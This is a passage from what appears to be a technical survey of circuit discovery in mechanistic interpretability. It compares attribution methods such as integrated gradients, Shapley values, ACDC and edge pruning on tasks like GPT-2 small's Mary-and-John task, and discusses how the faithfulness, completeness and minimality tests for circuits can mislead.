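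Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the slope over several points between the contrasting prompt and the original. In this example, five evenly spaced points are enough to give an estimate of 0.98. For edges, the score becomes

$$\text{IE}_{u \to v} \approx (a_u - a_u') \cdot \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{z=1}^{Z} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}\right|_{x' + \frac{z}{Z}(x - x')}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the input vectors of the two prompts, and $Z$ is the number of points, usually five. At each point, the researcher feeds in a blend of the two vectors, lets the network compute all later activations from that blend, and runs a backward pass. A slower version blends the activations inside the network instead, one layer at a time.

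### Shapley values and the two gates

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To apply them, let $v(S)$ be the logit difference when the components in the set $S$ keep their outputs and we replace all the others. The value of component $c$ among $n$ components is

$$\phi_c = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{c\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{c\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

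The square brackets contain the gain from adding $c$ to the set $S$. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $c$. The result is the average gain from adding $c$ over every order in which we could restore the components.

The two gates from the previous section show how the scores differ. Both inputs to each gate are 1, with a baseline of 0. The OR gate outputs 1 if either input is 1, and the AND gate outputs 1 only if both are.

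| Score of each input | OR gate: $\min(1,\ a+b)$ | AND gate: $\max(0,\ a+b-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution, if only the gate writes to the output | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient score at $a = b = 1$ | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient score at $a = b = 0$ | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients along the straight path | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At $a = b = 1$ the OR gate is at its maximum, so a small change in either input doesn't affect its output. The AND gate has a slope of 1 in each input. These scores match the effect of removing one input, and the scores at $a = b = 0$ match the effect of restoring one.

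On the straight path, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. The OR gate has a slope of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, while the AND gate has the reverse, so every average is 0.5. (Sampling only five points gives scores of 0.4 and 0.6 instead.) The Shapley values are also 0.5. Restoring the first input to the OR gate adds 1 and restoring the second adds nothing, while for the AND gate only the second adds 1.

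So neither integrated gradients nor Shapley values can be used to distinguish redundancy from joint need. But both methods give a redundant component some credit, while the gradient at the original prompt gives it none, and their scores for the two inputs add up to the gate's output of 1. The gradient scores at $a = b = 1$ add up to 0 for the OR gate and 2 for the AND gate.

To tell the gates apart, a researcher can compute the gradient at both prompts and keep the two scores separate. A component that scores low at the original prompt and high at the contrast prompt is probably redundant. A component with the opposite pattern is probably one of several that the network needs together. One of the methods that Méloux and colleagues tested averages the two scores, which gives 0.5 again.

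Integrated gradients can distinguish the two gates if their inputs are in different layers and neither input affects the other. The version that blends one layer at a time then changes $a$ while $b$ stays at 1, so it gives $a$ a score of 0 for the OR gate and 1 for the AND gate, just as removing one input does.

A Shapley value averages a component's effect over every combination of the other components, including the many in which the main name movers are missing. A backup name mover therefore gets credit even for sentences on which it does nothing in the intact model. This makes Shapley values better for listing every component that could produce the behaviour than for explaining a particular run.

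The costs differ even more than the scores. These are approximate figures for one pair of prompts in GPT-2 small:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, for components or edges | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients on the prompts, five points | 7 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients on the activations, five points in each of 12 layers | 60 | 60 |
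| Exact patching of every edge | 65,000 | 0 |
| Shapley values for 144 heads, from 100 random orders | 14,400 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values for 144 heads | $2^{144} \approx 2 \times 10^{43}$ | 0 |

### How the methods compare

The benchmark tests a scoring method by the circuits that it produces. Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes from each method's scores, from 0.1% of the network's edges up to all of them. For each size they measure faithfulness $f$, which is again 1 when the circuit matches the full model's logit difference. They summarise the resulting curve by two areas, with $k$ for the proportion of edges in the circuit $C_k$:

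$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task well and, like faithfulness, can exceed 1. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 when circuits behave exactly like the full model. The table gives both scores for the Mary-and-John task, measured on the benchmark's private test data. The last three rows come from a shared task that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues ran on the same benchmark and reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

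| Scoring method | GPT-2 small, CMD | GPT-2 small, CPR | Qwen2.5-0.5B, CMD | Qwen2.5-0.5B, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.01 | 2.39 | 0.48 | 1.20 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 1.26 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients on the prompts | 0.03 | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.73 |
| Integrated gradients on the activations | 0.02 | 1.84 | 0.01 | 1.61 |
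| Information flow routes | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Only edges with a stable sign | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Mueller and colleagues found that integrated gradients on the prompts did best on average across all the tasks, which also include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. In Qwen, plain edge attribution patching scored no better than chance on CPR, while integrated gradients scored 1.73. Flat stretches like the one in the attention example could explain the difference, but Mueller and colleagues did not test this.

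Exact patching is the best of the original methods on GPT-2 small but does badly on Qwen, which is surprising because the gradient methods all approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it was slow. They also point out that it scores each edge alone, while testing a circuit means ablating thousands at once. However, the learned-mask method handles many edges together, training a mask to keep as few as possible while preserving the model's behaviour. It did not perform best either.

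Information flow routes are the nearest thing in the benchmark to direct logit attribution. The method uses no contrasting prompt and no gradient. It measures how much of a receiver's input $a_v$ comes from each sender, with $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ for the sum of a vector's absolute entries:

$$\text{imp}(u,v) = \frac{\max(\lVert a_v \rVert_1 - \lVert a_u - a_v \rVert_1,\ 0)}{\sum_{u'} \max(\lVert a_v \rVert_1 - \lVert a_{u'} - a_v \rVert_1,\ 0)}$$

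This method scores a component by its share in a sum, taken at every component's input instead of only at the model's output. On the Mary-and-John task, it beat chance in GPT-2 small, but only barely in Qwen. These results are some evidence that shares are a poor substitute for causal estimates when the aim is to find a small working circuit.

The methods rank differently when the true circuit is known. Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer to perform the Mary-and-John task with a circuit they had specified, then measured how often each method ranked a true edge above a false one. Integrated gradients on the activations scored 81%, plain edge attribution patching scored 73%, and information flow routes and integrated gradients on the prompts tied at 71%. Exact patching scored 28%, below the 44% for random scores. One small network with an imposed circuit isn't enough to determine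 which method is best, but the tie shows that the benchmark's overall winner isn't clearly better at finding the true edges.

The benchmark's scores also give too little weight to small circuits. Both areas run over circuit sizes from 0% to 100%, so circuits with fewer than 5% of the edges make up only a twentieth of the range. Two methods could differ greatly on circuits with 1% of the edges and still have almost the same score. A random circuit scores about 0.75 on CMD because it does nothing until it contains more than half of the network, but researchers usually want much smaller circuits than that.

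In the shared task, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, got the best CPR by averaging each edge's scores from plain edge attribution patching, the two versions of integrated gradients and a learned mask. Over three combinations of model and task, the average reached a CPR of 1.83, compared with 1.59 for integrated gradients on the prompts, while CMD was 0.03 for both. They also tried taking the highest score, which roughly amounts to including edges that any method selects, and the lowest, which roughly amounts to including only those that all of them select, but the plain average worked best. They had tuned the mask's settings to the benchmark's two measures, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tests.

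The other two entries in the table changed what they selected or scored. One kept only edges whose scores had the same sign across resampled data, which Arad and colleagues suggest stabilised its circuits. Its distances were low on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients on the prompts. The other entry scored whole paths from input to output, which worked well in GPT-2 small and badly in Qwen.

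### How much the scores vary

Benchmark figures average over many prompts, but an edge's score can differ a lot from one prompt to the next. Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for each input in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Some of this variation is real. If an edge scores 1 for one order of the names and 0 for the other, its mean and its standard deviation are both 0.5, and collecting more prompts won't change that. The extra spread in the approximate scores is estimation error.

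Averaging over prompts reduces the uncertainty about the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 500 prompts give an estimate of the mean to within about 4.5%, which is precise enough to identify the strongest edges. Many edges near the cut-off may differ by less than that, so chance partly determines which of them are included in the circuit.

To measure the effect on circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and found a circuit from each. The average overlap between two such circuits, across three models and three tasks, was 0.56, compared with 0.79 for circuits from newly generated datasets and 0.80 for those from paraphrased prompts. They conclude that the mechanism is more robust to rewording than to sampling. But a newly generated dataset is also a new sample, so the gap may have another cause, such as the size of the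 datasets.

They also varied the method's settings. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven configurations gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges for the Mary-and-John task. One nine-edge circuit shared only one edge with the most typical circuit. The circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on 69% to 82% of inputs. The experiment therefore shows that tiny circuits that mostly fail can differ almost completely, but it is weaker evidence about circuits that work.

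Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) found much more stable circuits in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, which studies how models choose between a person and a thing, for example after "The bridge was inspected by the". They used integrated gradients on three samples of prompts, and the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0 in all four models. Unlike Méloux and colleagues, they first discarded prompts on which the model failed or had only a narrow preference. Large circuits aren't always stable, however. Rai and colleagues found that circuits of about 1,600 edges from two halves of one dataset overlapped by only 0.58.

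Given this spread, a circuit reported without a measure of stability is hard to interpret. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

### Grouping components that contribute together

The methods so far give each component its own score and leave the researcher to work out which components act together. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, look for the groups directly. They worked mainly with ResNet-50, an image classifier whose layers consist of channels, each of which applies the same filter across the whole image. Their method has three steps:

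1. For each of 50,000 images, use integrated gradients to compute how much each channel in a layer contributes to the model's top class.
2. Collect the results in a table of channels by images.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on this table, so that it rewrites each image's contributions as a sum of a few modes, where a mode is a weighted group of channels.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder works on activations, so it groups units that are active together even if the network doesn't use them to produce its answer. A mode instead groups channels that act together on the output. In the middle layers, modes matched image classes more closely than activation-based groups did. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best-matching modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on other classes.

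This helps with distributed representations, because channels that are each too weak to pass a threshold could still form one mode if they contribute on the same images.

Comparing attributions across inputs could also separate the two gates. When only $a$ is on, integrated gradients assigns $a$ a contribution of 1 in the OR gate and 0 in the AND gate. The AND gate's inputs therefore contribute only together, while each of the OR gate's inputs sometimes contributes alone. A decomposition could in principle find one mode for the AND gate and two for the OR gate if the data include cases with only one input on. Melander and colleagues didn't test this.

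Melander and colleagues have only examined how the approach's computation scales to language models, so its use on them is still a proposal. The approach worked on a vision transformer, but removing channels was less effective there than in ResNet-50. Melander and colleagues also built the modes from positive contributions only, so a head such as 10.7, which lowers the right answer's score, would not appear in any mode unless researchers included negative contributions.

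### From a ranking to a list of parts

After scoring the components, the researcher still has to decide which to call parts, including how to treat negative scores. Taking the highest scores favours edges that help the right answer, while taking the largest absolute values also includes edges that oppose it. Mueller and colleagues use the highest scores to compute CPR and the absolute values to compute CMD. Head 10.7's strongest edges could therefore belong to one circuit but not the other, even when both circuits are chosen from the same scores.

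The selected edges also have to connect the input to the output, and the top 100 edges may not include any complete path between them. A greedy search avoids this by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that attaches to the circuit so far. It can leave out a high-scoring edge because the edges that would connect it score too low. Mueller and colleagues needed this search only for information flow routes and otherwise took the top edges.

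The remaining choice is where to cut off the ranking. Occasionally a ranking has a natural break. Punzo and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's first MLP scored 1.18 above the next component on their task. But in Qwen3-4B, the top two components scored about 0.034 and the third was only about 0.007 lower. Most researchers set a number of edges, a minimum score or a target for the whole circuit. Punzo and colleagues chose the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness, which took 1.74% of the edges in Qwen3-4B and 7% to 13% in the other three models. The scores give no reason to choose 85% over 80% or 95%, and a different target could have selected different edges.

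Statistical cut-offs look less arbitrary, but they measure reliability rather than importance. A researcher can keep only edges whose average score has the same sign in nearly every resample, or, as Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest, only those that most repeated searches select. Both rules remove edges that were included by chance. With enough prompts, however, even a tiny effect gets a consistent sign, so the list from a sign test would grow with the dataset even though the network had not changed.

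The cut-off is easier to defend when the purpose of the list is clear. Disabling a behaviour requires a low cut-off and some allowance for backup components. Researchers who only want to describe the main steps can set it higher and report how much of the logit difference their description leaves out. Publishing the scores with the list lets others see which components fell just short.

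## Testing whether the selected set is the right one

Edges that score well individually can still fail to reproduce the behaviour as a set. Some methods therefore select the set directly, either by deleting edges one at a time or by training a mask over all of them at once.

### Deleting edges one at a time

The best-known deletion method is ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The search starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. Each edge goes through three steps:

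1. Replace what the edge carries with its value on a contrasting prompt.
2. Measure how far the output distribution now is from the full model's, using the KL divergence.
3. If the divergence grew by less than a threshold $\tau$, delete the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.

With $G$ for the full model, $H$ for what is left of the graph so far and $e$ for the edge, the condition for deleting is

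$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\Vert\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\Vert\, H) < \tau$$

One test task was Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with two digits above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. This is a good result but not an independent check, because those researchers had used similar patching experiments. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from contrasting prompts, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

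The order of deletion can also matter, as it did in one of the paper's experiments. For example, if both inputs to an OR gate are on, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Small increases in divergence can accumulate, because ACDC compares each deletion with the graph left by earlier deletions. With a threshold of 0.01, a hundred deletions that each raise the divergence by 0.009 would all pass, raising it by 0.9 in total.

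### Training a mask

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give every edge a number $z$ between 0 and 1. Each component $i$ then receives a blend of two runs:

$$y_i = f_i\Bigl(\sum_j \bigl[z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $y_j$ is the output of an earlier component $j$ on the original prompt, and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the contrasting one. Gradient descent adjusts only the masks, not the model's weights. One term of the loss keeps the output close to the full model's, and a second pushes more of the masks to zero. At the end, masks above a cut-off such as 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0.

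Training the masks together accounts for how edges depend on one another. On a version of the Mary-and-John task with 30 templates, Edge Pruning needed 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method for the same faithfulness. It also recovered both compiled circuits perfectly. Bhaskar and colleagues tested their circuits on examples held out from the search, which they say earlier work had not done. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, they found circuits of about 1,500 edges that matched the model at evaluating Boolean expressions.

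Gao and colleagues trained masks over nodes in their sparse models, which gave much smaller circuits than attribution scores did at every level of performance. They also fitted a scale and a shift to each circuit's final logits, because the circuits were often badly calibrated. A circuit can therefore meet their standard even if it favours the right outputs too strongly or too weakly.

Neither deletion nor an ordinary mask has any reason to keep both inputs of an OR gate. DiscoGP, a method from Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, does have one. It trains masks over single weights as well as edges, and it also looks at what the circuit leaves behind. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as a weighted sum, which in slightly different notation is

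$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first term penalises the circuit for departing from the full model's answers, and the last penalises it for size. The middle term penalises the rest of the network for assigning unequal probabilities to the possible answers. If one input of the OR gate stayed outside the circuit, the rest of the network would still answer correctly, so a large enough $\lambda_c$ brings both inputs in. It can also bring in standing conditions, since the rest of the network fails without those too.

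Any method that trains on a score will tend to do well on it. Testing on new prompts guards against a chance fit to the old ones, but not against a circuit that has adapted to the replacement values used in training.

### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues proposed the standard criteria for testing a circuit along with their own 2022 circuit. Let $M$ be the model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when we ablate everything outside $C$. The sign $\setminus$ means "without".

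| Criterion | Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ | Small |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$ | Small for every subset $K$ of the circuit |
| Minimality | $\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$ | For each component $v$, large for at least one subset $K$ of the other components |

Faithfulness concerns only the set as a whole, so a faithful circuit can contain any number of idle heads and leave out every backup head. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to respond in the same way when any subset $K$ of the circuit's components is removed from both. If $K$ is empty, this is the same as faithfulness. If $K$ is the whole circuit, it tests whether the rest of the model can still do the task, which is close to what DiscoGP's middle term measures. Under minimality, a component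 belongs in the circuit if removing it matters in at least one damaged version of the circuit.

For the OR gate with inputs $a$ and $b$ both on, the circuit $\{a\}$ is faithful because it outputs 1, as the model does. If we remove $a$ from both the circuit and the model, the circuit outputs 0 but the model still outputs 1 through $b$, so the circuit is incomplete. The circuit $\{a, b\}$ is complete, and it is minimal because removing either input changes the output once the other is gone. By these criteria, both of a person's kidneys count as parts, and so do the backup name movers.

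The criteria don't settle whether the head that writes the same vector on every sentence counts as part of the behaviour, because whether it passes the minimality test still depends on the type of ablation.

### The Mary-and-John circuit

The first version of the 2022 paper reports a logit difference of 3.56 for the model and a gap of 0.46 between the model and the circuit, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Every MLP kept running during the test, so the 87% measures the 26 heads and all the MLPs together.

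Every component passed the minimality test, but the weakest changed the logit difference by only about 1% of the original. A test that accepts such a small change is easy to pass, particularly since the researchers could choose a different $K$ for each component.

The circuit did worse on completeness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Knocking out random subsets or whole classes of heads in both the circuit and the model left only small gaps between the two. A greedy search, which built up $K$ step by step to make the gap as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original preference. The subsets it found mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of them.

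"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which omitted the backup and negative name movers and some of the early heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, presumably because omitting the negative heads made up for other losses. Anyone who went by faithfulness alone would have chosen the simpler circuit. Testing random subsets was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large completeness gaps in both circuits.

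Later retests of the full circuit gave very different results. Yu and colleagues report that published circuits, including this one, perform near chance when zeros replace the rest of the network. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the rest with values from other prompts and found that the circuit agreed almost perfectly with the model.

| Retest | What replaced the rest | Measure | Result |
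|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Averages over sentences with three names | Logit difference | 87% of the model's |
| Yu and colleagues | Zeros | Accuracy | Near chance |
| Geng and colleagues | Values from other prompts | Agreement with the model's answer | 99% |

These results are compatible. A circuit can lose 13% of the logit difference and still give the right name the higher logit on nearly every sentence. Zeroing the components outside the circuit also removes the constant signals the heads normally receive, whereas replacing their outputs with averages preserves those signals. Yu and colleagues consider zeros the fairest test because averages and borrowed values often retain traces of the original input. But averages over sentences with three unrelated names carry no information about which name is right. The near-chance result therefore shows mainly that the heads need support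 from outside the circuit, and is weaker evidence that they don't select the name.

### Hypothesis tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced thresholds such as "87% is good enough" with statistical tests. They examined six published circuits, two from compiled programs and four for the following tasks: induction (continuing a repeated sequence), the Mary-and-John task, Greater-Than, and Docstring (completing Python documentation).

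| Test | Procedure | The circuit fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Compare the scores of circuit and model on each prompt | One of them wins clearly more often than the other |
| Independence | Remove the circuit and score what is left | The remaining network's scores still depend on the model's |
| Minimality | Add random paths to the circuit, and compare deleting one of their edges with deleting a real one | Some real edge matters no more than the added ones |

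The two compiled circuits behaved as expected, but none of the four circuits from trained models passed all three tests. Induction passed two, and Docstring passed minimality. Shi and colleagues could delete 20% of the edges in two of the circuits with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all three assume that the circuit is good and look for evidence against it. A circuit can therefore pass because the researcher used too few prompts. The equivalence test also doesn't measure how far the circuit's scores are from the model's. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail, but one that scored far above it on half of the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass.

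The minimality test is also stricter about redundancy than the 2022 criterion. It deletes one edge at a time, so each input of an OR gate looks unnecessary. Adding backups to make a circuit complete could therefore cause it to fail this test.

Shi and colleagues also offer easier tests that compare a circuit with random subnetworks, and the published circuits differed greatly from these. In a similar comparison, Punzo and colleagues found that their circuits for distinguishing people from things were 86 to 94 percentage points more faithful than random sets of edges. A circuit should pass such a test, but passing proves little, since a small random set of edges rarely connects enough of the network to do anything.

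### Grades of minimality

"Minimal" can mean several things, which Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort into four grades. Their example is a toy network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0$$

The sign $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six components with $\oplus$. Equal values cancel in pairs, so the output is $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful here only if it gives the right output on every input.

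| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | $v_1$ |

(Hadad and colleagues illustrate the weakest grade with $v_1$ to $v_5$, but that set is also locally minimal.)

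Deleting components one at a time works badly here. The search can remove only $v_6$ from the full network, because removing any other single component either loses $v_1$ or leaves another component uncancelled. It stops with five components, although $v_1$ alone would be enough. Removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together would have been harmless. Two subset-minimal circuits can also have no components in common, as with $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$.

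One pass of deletion guarantees a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary scores don't have this property. If we call a circuit faithful when its gap is at most 0.2, the 13-head circuit for Mary and John passes, but the 26-head circuit that contains it fails.

Hadad and colleagues restore monotonicity by demanding more of a circuit. It must match the model within a tolerance over a continuous range of inputs, whatever values the rest of the network could take over a range at least as wide. If a circuit works for all of those values, then letting one more component compute its own value can't break it. (The proof also needs any mixture of reachable values from different components to count as reachable.)

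The next step is to find blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The two inputs of an OR gate together form a blocking set, though neither does alone. If faithfulness is monotonic, the smallest collection that includes a member of every blocking set is the smallest faithful circuit. For the OR gate, that is one input. Cardinal minimality, the strongest grade, therefore excludes redundant parts by design, so a cardinally minimal circuit isn't necessarily a complete list of the components that contribute.

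### What a proof costs

Hadad and colleagues tested their method on four image datasets, using software that can prove statements about a network's outputs for every input in a range. When they selected circuits by sampling inputs, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits, depending on the dataset, stayed faithful throughout the range. Circuits found with proofs always stayed faithful and were only slightly larger. On the CIFAR-10 images, for example, they had 19.2 components instead of 16.5. But finding each circuit on those images took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second, and the proof software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

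Even when each faithfulness test takes little compute, the number of tests limits which grade a researcher can reach. Hadad and colleagues credit Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham's 2025 study of the computational complexity of circuit discovery with the quasi-minimal grade and a fast way to reach it. The method puts the components in a fixed order and uses binary search to find a point where removing one more component makes the circuit unfaithful. Such a point must exist because the whole network is faithful and the empty one isn't.

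A binary search over the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small takes about 15 tests. One pass of deletion takes 32,491, and repeating the pass until no single edge can be removed takes on the order of a billion in the worst case. Checking every subset is infeasible. Blocking sets can shorten the search for the smallest circuit, but the final step is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. The binary search is the fastest method but also the least informative, because it guarantees only that one component of the circuit is indispensable and doesn't show whether the rest do anything.

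### Keeping a node or keeping an edge

Faithfulness scores depend on the ablation, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argued in a 2024 paper on why such metrics are not robust. They also depend on exactly what a researcher keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues compare two ways of running the same circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. They say that most studies work at this component level.

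In GPT-2 small, the first MLP has 408 outgoing edges if we count each head's query, key and value inputs separately. If a circuit selects only one of them, source-level evaluation includes the other 407 as well. On a copying task in five language models, including these unselected edges raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Source-level evaluation is a legitimate test of a claim about components. The 2022 circuit, for instance, is a claim about heads, and its 87% score was for heads. The inflation becomes misleading when someone uses the score to support a particular wiring diagram. Geng and colleagues found the same difference in a benchmark of small models with known mechanisms. They had to expand one circuit's 30 listed edges to 587 to reproduce how it ran as a set of nodes.

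### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so Geng and colleagues asked how often it picks the worse of two. They compared only circuits of equal size, because a larger one would have an advantage, and gave each circuit two scores:

- **Faithfulness** is the KL divergence between circuit and model on 100 prompts, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.
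- **Held-out behaviour** is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts, with values from other prompts in place of everything outside the circuit. (For Greater-Than, they counted valid answers instead.)

Faithfulness misranks a pair if it prefers the circuit with the worse held-out behaviour. To show that this can happen without any search, Geng and colleagues first made rivals by hand, swapping some edges of a known circuit for edges outside it. They then ran four discovery methods 30 times each on 14 tasks. Four of the tasks had published circuits in ordinary language models, and ten came from the benchmark with known mechanisms. These are the misranking rates for the ordinary models, with the average loss in held-out behaviour among misranked pairs in brackets:

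| Discovery method | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| The same with integrated gradients | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Trained edge mask | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The columns differ in what replaced the rest of the network when faithfulness was measured. Other scores, such as the logit difference, gave similar rates.

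Geng and colleagues argue that a circuit's score can be misleading because of what they call context distortion. The components in the circuit still compute normally, but some of their inputs come from replaced signals. A circuit can score well because it happens to tolerate the replacements, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less well than a rival circuit.

To test this, they picked 100 misranked pairs in which the better circuit was ahead by at least half a point and the wrong preference also appeared on the second set of prompts. They left both circuits unchanged and restored some of the signals outside them to their values in the intact model. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. This worked for 96 pairs. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of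 the groups of signals, typically the inputs to a single component.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals can determine which circuit ranks higher. It would be more convincing alongside results from the same search on correctly ranked pairs, since 50 attempts might overturn many of those rankings too. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a restored signal may supply information that the circuit could not have computed itself. They suggest that future methods test whether the sources of a component's inputs belong in the circuit when those inputs change the ranking.

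The misranking rates need more caution, because held-out behaviour, the standard for judging the score, has the same weakness. It is also measured by running the circuit with values from other prompts in place of the rest of the network, so it may be distorted too. The lower rates in the first column are partly expected, because it is the only column where both scores use the same kind of replacement. The losses in that column are also small. With 100 prompts and three replacements for each, a loss of one to two points is roughly three to six answers out of 300, so some of these pairs are probably near-ties that a different sample would reverse.

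The benchmark with known mechanisms avoids part of this problem. On one of its tasks, when faithfulness was measured with zero ablation, a deliberately altered circuit scored higher than the true one in 72% of comparisons. The outputs of these higher-scoring circuits matched the model's 61 percentage points less often on average than the true circuit's did. Sampling noise can't explain this result. For ordinary models, it is safer to conclude that a small lead in faithfulness is not a good reason to choose one circuit over another.

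### An order for the checks

Punzo and colleagues give a workable example of combining several tests. They chose a circuit by its faithfulness, compared it with random edges, checked its stability across samples, and then removed it from the model to see whether the behaviour depended on it. A fuller sequence might run as follows.

| Check | What a failure indicates |
|---|---|
| 1. Run the circuit on new prompts with only its selected edges, separately for each version of the task | A step is missing. If the circuit works once its components keep all their outgoing edges, the components may be right but the wiring is not |
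| 2. Compare it with random circuits of the same size | The score is too easy to reach, or the circuit does nothing special |
| 3. Repeat the first check with averages, values from other prompts, and zeros | If only zeros cause a failure, the circuit probably relies on a standing condition outside it. If the result varies between other prompts, it depends on particular outside signals |
| 4. Remove the circuit from the full model | If the behaviour survives, other components can produce it |
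| 5. Remove the same parts from circuit and model, and search for the parts that make the two differ most | The circuit leaves out a backup, an opposing head or some other reaction to damage |
| 6. Delete its edges singly, then in groups | Some edges are idle, duplicate one another or cancel out |
| 7. Repeat the search on resampled prompts | The choice of edges depends partly on the sample |

Most circuits will fail at least one of these checks, and some failures matter only for certain claims. For example, a circuit can fail the fourth check and still describe how GPT-2 small normally chooses "Mary".

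Researchers should search for missing parts before pruning. Pruning first is likely to remove backup components, and the circuit will then fail the completeness test because they are missing.

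## When different sets pass the same tests

More than one set of components can pass all of these checks. If the sets that pass are quite different, finding one of them doesn't tell us which components are parts of the behaviour.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

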